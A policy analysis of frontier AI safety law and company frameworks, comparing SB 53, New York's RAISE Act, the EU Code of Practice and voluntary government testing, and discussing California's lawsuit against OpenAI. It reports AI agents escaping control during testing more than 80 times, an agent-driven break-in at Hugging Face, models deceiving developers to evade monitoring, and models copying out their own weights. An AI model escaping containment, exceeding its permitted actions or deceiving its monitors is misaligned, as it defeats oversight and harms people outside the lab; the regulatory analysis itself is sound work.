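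Every large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles ten subjects. One is securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Another is the risk of catastrophe from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company.

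The law doesn't define "unreleased". The word most naturally refers to weights that the developer hasn't published, including those of a closed model already on sale. But a developer could argue that it covers only models that haven't launched. The duty to describe how the developer protects the weights would then end at launch, when the number of copies grows.

The law also does not specify how strong the protection must be. A company could apparently comply with a framework designed to stop only amateur attackers, provided it described its practices honestly and followed them. Companies can face penalties for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

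When a developer deploys a model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, its risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore let METR test a checkpoint without publishing a report. Project Glasswing would almost certainly count as deployment, because the partners used Mythos Preview for their own security work. A model used only inside the company doesn't need a report.

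Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. A model that spends six weeks in internal use, as Mythos Preview did, could be released before the next quarterly summary is due.

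The biggest gap is in incident reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model, the developer wouldn't have to tell the state until somebody was hurt as a result, which might be a year later. Developers do have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

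Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, about 1.3 percent of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. Employees who work on safety risks can sue, but only under the law's whistleblower protections, for instance if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law doesn't require them.

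Nolan (2026) reported an early dispute over SB 53 in February. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 holds companies to safety frameworks they write themselves, it gives them little reason to write those frameworks clearly.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

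New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the act now closely tracks the California law, with a few important differences. As in California, the heaviest duties fall on large developers, which must publish frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap on penalties at $1 million per violation.

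Who enforces the law may be the most important difference for security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make and enforce rules. The department, which already supervises banks, could write more specific requirements than the statute contains, though nobody knows yet whether it will.

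Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument works well for test results, which outsiders can compare with how the model behaves, but less well for the security of weights, which they can't observe. SB 53 lets developers redact whatever they need to protect their cybersecurity. This is reasonable because an attacker would read the framework too, but it means the public has to trust developers about the redacted parts.

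Congress may override these laws before anyone learns how well they work. A House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws, but with a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. Both proposals were only drafts. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the House draft could remove the duties on internal use without necessarily replacing them with similar ones.

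### The European Union's named attacker

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

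A developer that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include at least insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the developer should expect given what its models can do. This is more demanding than SB 53, because a reader can compare the named attackers with the model's abilities. For example, a developer that built an expert hacking model would have to explain why it planned only for petty criminals. But the Code doesn't assign a RAND level to each capability, so developers still have a lot of discretion.

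Insiders are a good test of how far this goes. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four measures that the Code requires against them:

- background checks on employees and contractors who can read or write unreleased parameters, or might reasonably get that access
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes around models, to make it harder for a model to copy out its own weights
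- checks of the training data for signs of tampering

Developers must also get regular independent security reviews. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from insiders who already have access to systems that process the weights, and it is unclear whether the Commission would accept a Security Goal with the same exclusion.

The Code applies throughout a model's life. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, notes that developers must bring a model's risks to an acceptable level before they proceed with it. The duty to protect the weights lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes them, so it continues after a closed model goes on sale. The Code therefore avoids the ambiguity of the term "unreleased" in California's law.

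Before putting a model on the market, developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. According to the law firm BCLP, they must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly qualify, so a developer might have to report a theft to the EU but not to California.

The Code also gives outside evaluators a larger role than American law does. Before release, developers must generally have independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, unless it closely resembles one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must give some independent researchers free access, including to versions with the fewest safety measures. In California, a developer only has to describe how it uses third parties and report how far they were involved.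 It could lawfully involve none if its framework allowed that.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, far more than California's $1 million. But the AI Act mainly concerns models that a company places on the European market. It may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research and never sells, even if the model would be dangerous if stolen.

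### Government testing before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

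Thirty days is long by recent standards. METR had only three weeks with GPT-5 before its launch, so a full thirty-day government review would have had to start before METR's evaluation.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration met its 1 August deadline for writing the detailed framework but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models qualify, what happens if a test goes badly, or how the government protects its own access to the models. That protection matters because every agency that tests an unreleased model adds people who can log in to it.

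Older arrangements are also voluntary. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US government's AI institute access to major models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under similar agreements, and no British law lets it require companies to submit to testing. Developers that want a good relationship with either government still have a strong reason to cooperate, especially since June, when the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two released models. None of these agreements gives the public a right to know when a company refuses a request.

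### What the companies promise

SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework enforceable, so it matters exactly which capability triggers which protection, and when.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require ASL-3 security whenever Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard a model required, it had to hold the model back or stop training. Shortly before applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders, which made the standard considerably easier to meet on time.

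In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop on its own. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and that no company could reach the highest security levels without government help. It now publishes risk reports and sets public security goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, but missing a goal doesn't automatically halt anything. The argument about competitors is reasonable against pausing all training but weaker against promising a particular level of security. A company can limit who reads its weights whatever its rivals do, although the limits would slow its research.

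The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" in one of them needed adequate safeguards before deployment. A model rated "Critical", meaning it could open up entirely new ways to cause severe harm, also needed them during development. The break-in at Hugging Face showed the weakness of tying safeguards for High models mainly to release, since the models did the damage during testing. OpenAI has since required monitoring during evaluations and training, before release.

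The 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's and has the same drawback, which is that if every developer adopts such a clause, one careless release could weaken all their policies.

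Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels directly, so it is the easiest policy to compare with RAND's work. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. The strictest protection therefore applies to models that could help a thief build better models. This makes sense if the main worry is a rival state catching up, but it is harder to defend if the worry is a terrorist getting expert weapons help from a stolen model, since SL2 is meant to stop individual professional hackers but not criminal groups or insiders.

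Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models with advanced AI research abilities. It described its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, arguing that one company's precautions do little good if others don't take them.

Google DeepMind's security levels and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard both cover the theft of model weights. Neither sets an equivalent standard for training methods, which companies protect like other trade secrets. A company's executives and internal committees decide whether its model has crossed a threshold, and outside evaluators contribute evidence if the company invites them. An outsider who disagrees with the decision can complain to California's attorney general but can't make the company repeat the test.

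### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office had subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit will test whether a developer can be liable for how it runs an evaluation before a model's public release.

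The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of putting safeguards in its public models but deliberately removing or omitting them during training and testing. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without proper oversight. It also argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control, and that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

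The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by sending little more than public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri also said the company would keep working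 constructively with the attorney general.

Evaluators have good reason to remove safeguards during a test, and a court order requiring filters in every test would hide the abilities that regulators worry about. But the state's complaint is mostly about the combination of unfiltered models, a leaky test environment and poor monitoring. A court could hold OpenAI responsible for containment without discouraging the tests. Similar problems at other companies support OpenAI's claim that containment is hard, but they do little to rebut the charge that it misled the public.

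The state's case has difficulties too. It was brought under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI. A public nuisance has to interfere with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which is serious for those customers but affects few people, so the state relies heavily on possible future harm. The figure of 80 incidents is also hard to judge without knowing their severity, because an agent that sent one forbidden web request might count the same as a swarm that took over a research cluster.

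SB 53's reporting rule fits this case badly, because it counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any. The clause on deceptive models might apply, though OpenAI could argue that the behaviour arose within an evaluation. The state would then have to show that the evaluation wasn't designed to elicit that kind of deception.

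The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost them $400,000 in total. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and is asking for a court order to change how the company works. Such an order could impose specific rules on internal testing, which no American statute described here does.

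### Where the rules leave gaps

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Before release | At or after release | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Framework covering weights and internal use, confidential risk summaries | Public report at deployment; reports of some incidents in any phase | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | Published framework | Disclosures and incident reports | New York's financial regulator |
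| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | Named attackers, protected weights, outside evaluation, report to the AI Office | Continued security and evaluator access, breach reports within five days | European Commission |
| US and UK government testing | Voluntary | Early access by agreement | Further testing by agreement | Nobody |
| Company frameworks | Set by each company | Security that depends on capability | Filters and monitoring | The company, and California for a large developer's published framework |

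Before release, the rules as written cover theft and tampering better than other risks. California and the EU both require developers to address the security of unreleased weights, and the EU also requires checks for poisoned training data. But neither requires defences strong enough to stop a nation-state, and only the EU would clearly learn of a theft that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

Requirements are lighter for models that a company uses only internally. California receives confidential summaries about this use, and the EU's rules apply most clearly to models being prepared for market. A company that doesn't release its best model can therefore avoid the public report, the market report and the government preview, all of which depend on release. This gives companies a reason to keep models internal, even though these may be the models a national government would most like to steal.

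Laws and company policies still address misuse by customers mainly at release. This makes sense because a developer can't filter customers' requests before it has customers, though it can test the filters beforehand.

None of these rules requires a developer to protect its training methods in either phase. Trade secret law can punish a thief, as it did Linwei Ding, but it didn't require Google to detect his uploads, which went on for 11 months. SB 53 mentions trade secrets only to let companies keep them out of published documents and official reports. Lawmakers may assume that companies will guard their own secrets without being told, and a duty to do so could stop researchers from publishing useful safety work. But a theft may harm other people more than it harms the company. If a stolen method helps a hostile state build a dangerous model, the developer loses some of its lead, but the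 model also endangers people outside the company.

Similarly, none of the rules in the table requires a developer to detect or prevent distillation, which copies a model through its outputs. The bill before Congress would punish foreign companies that distil American models.
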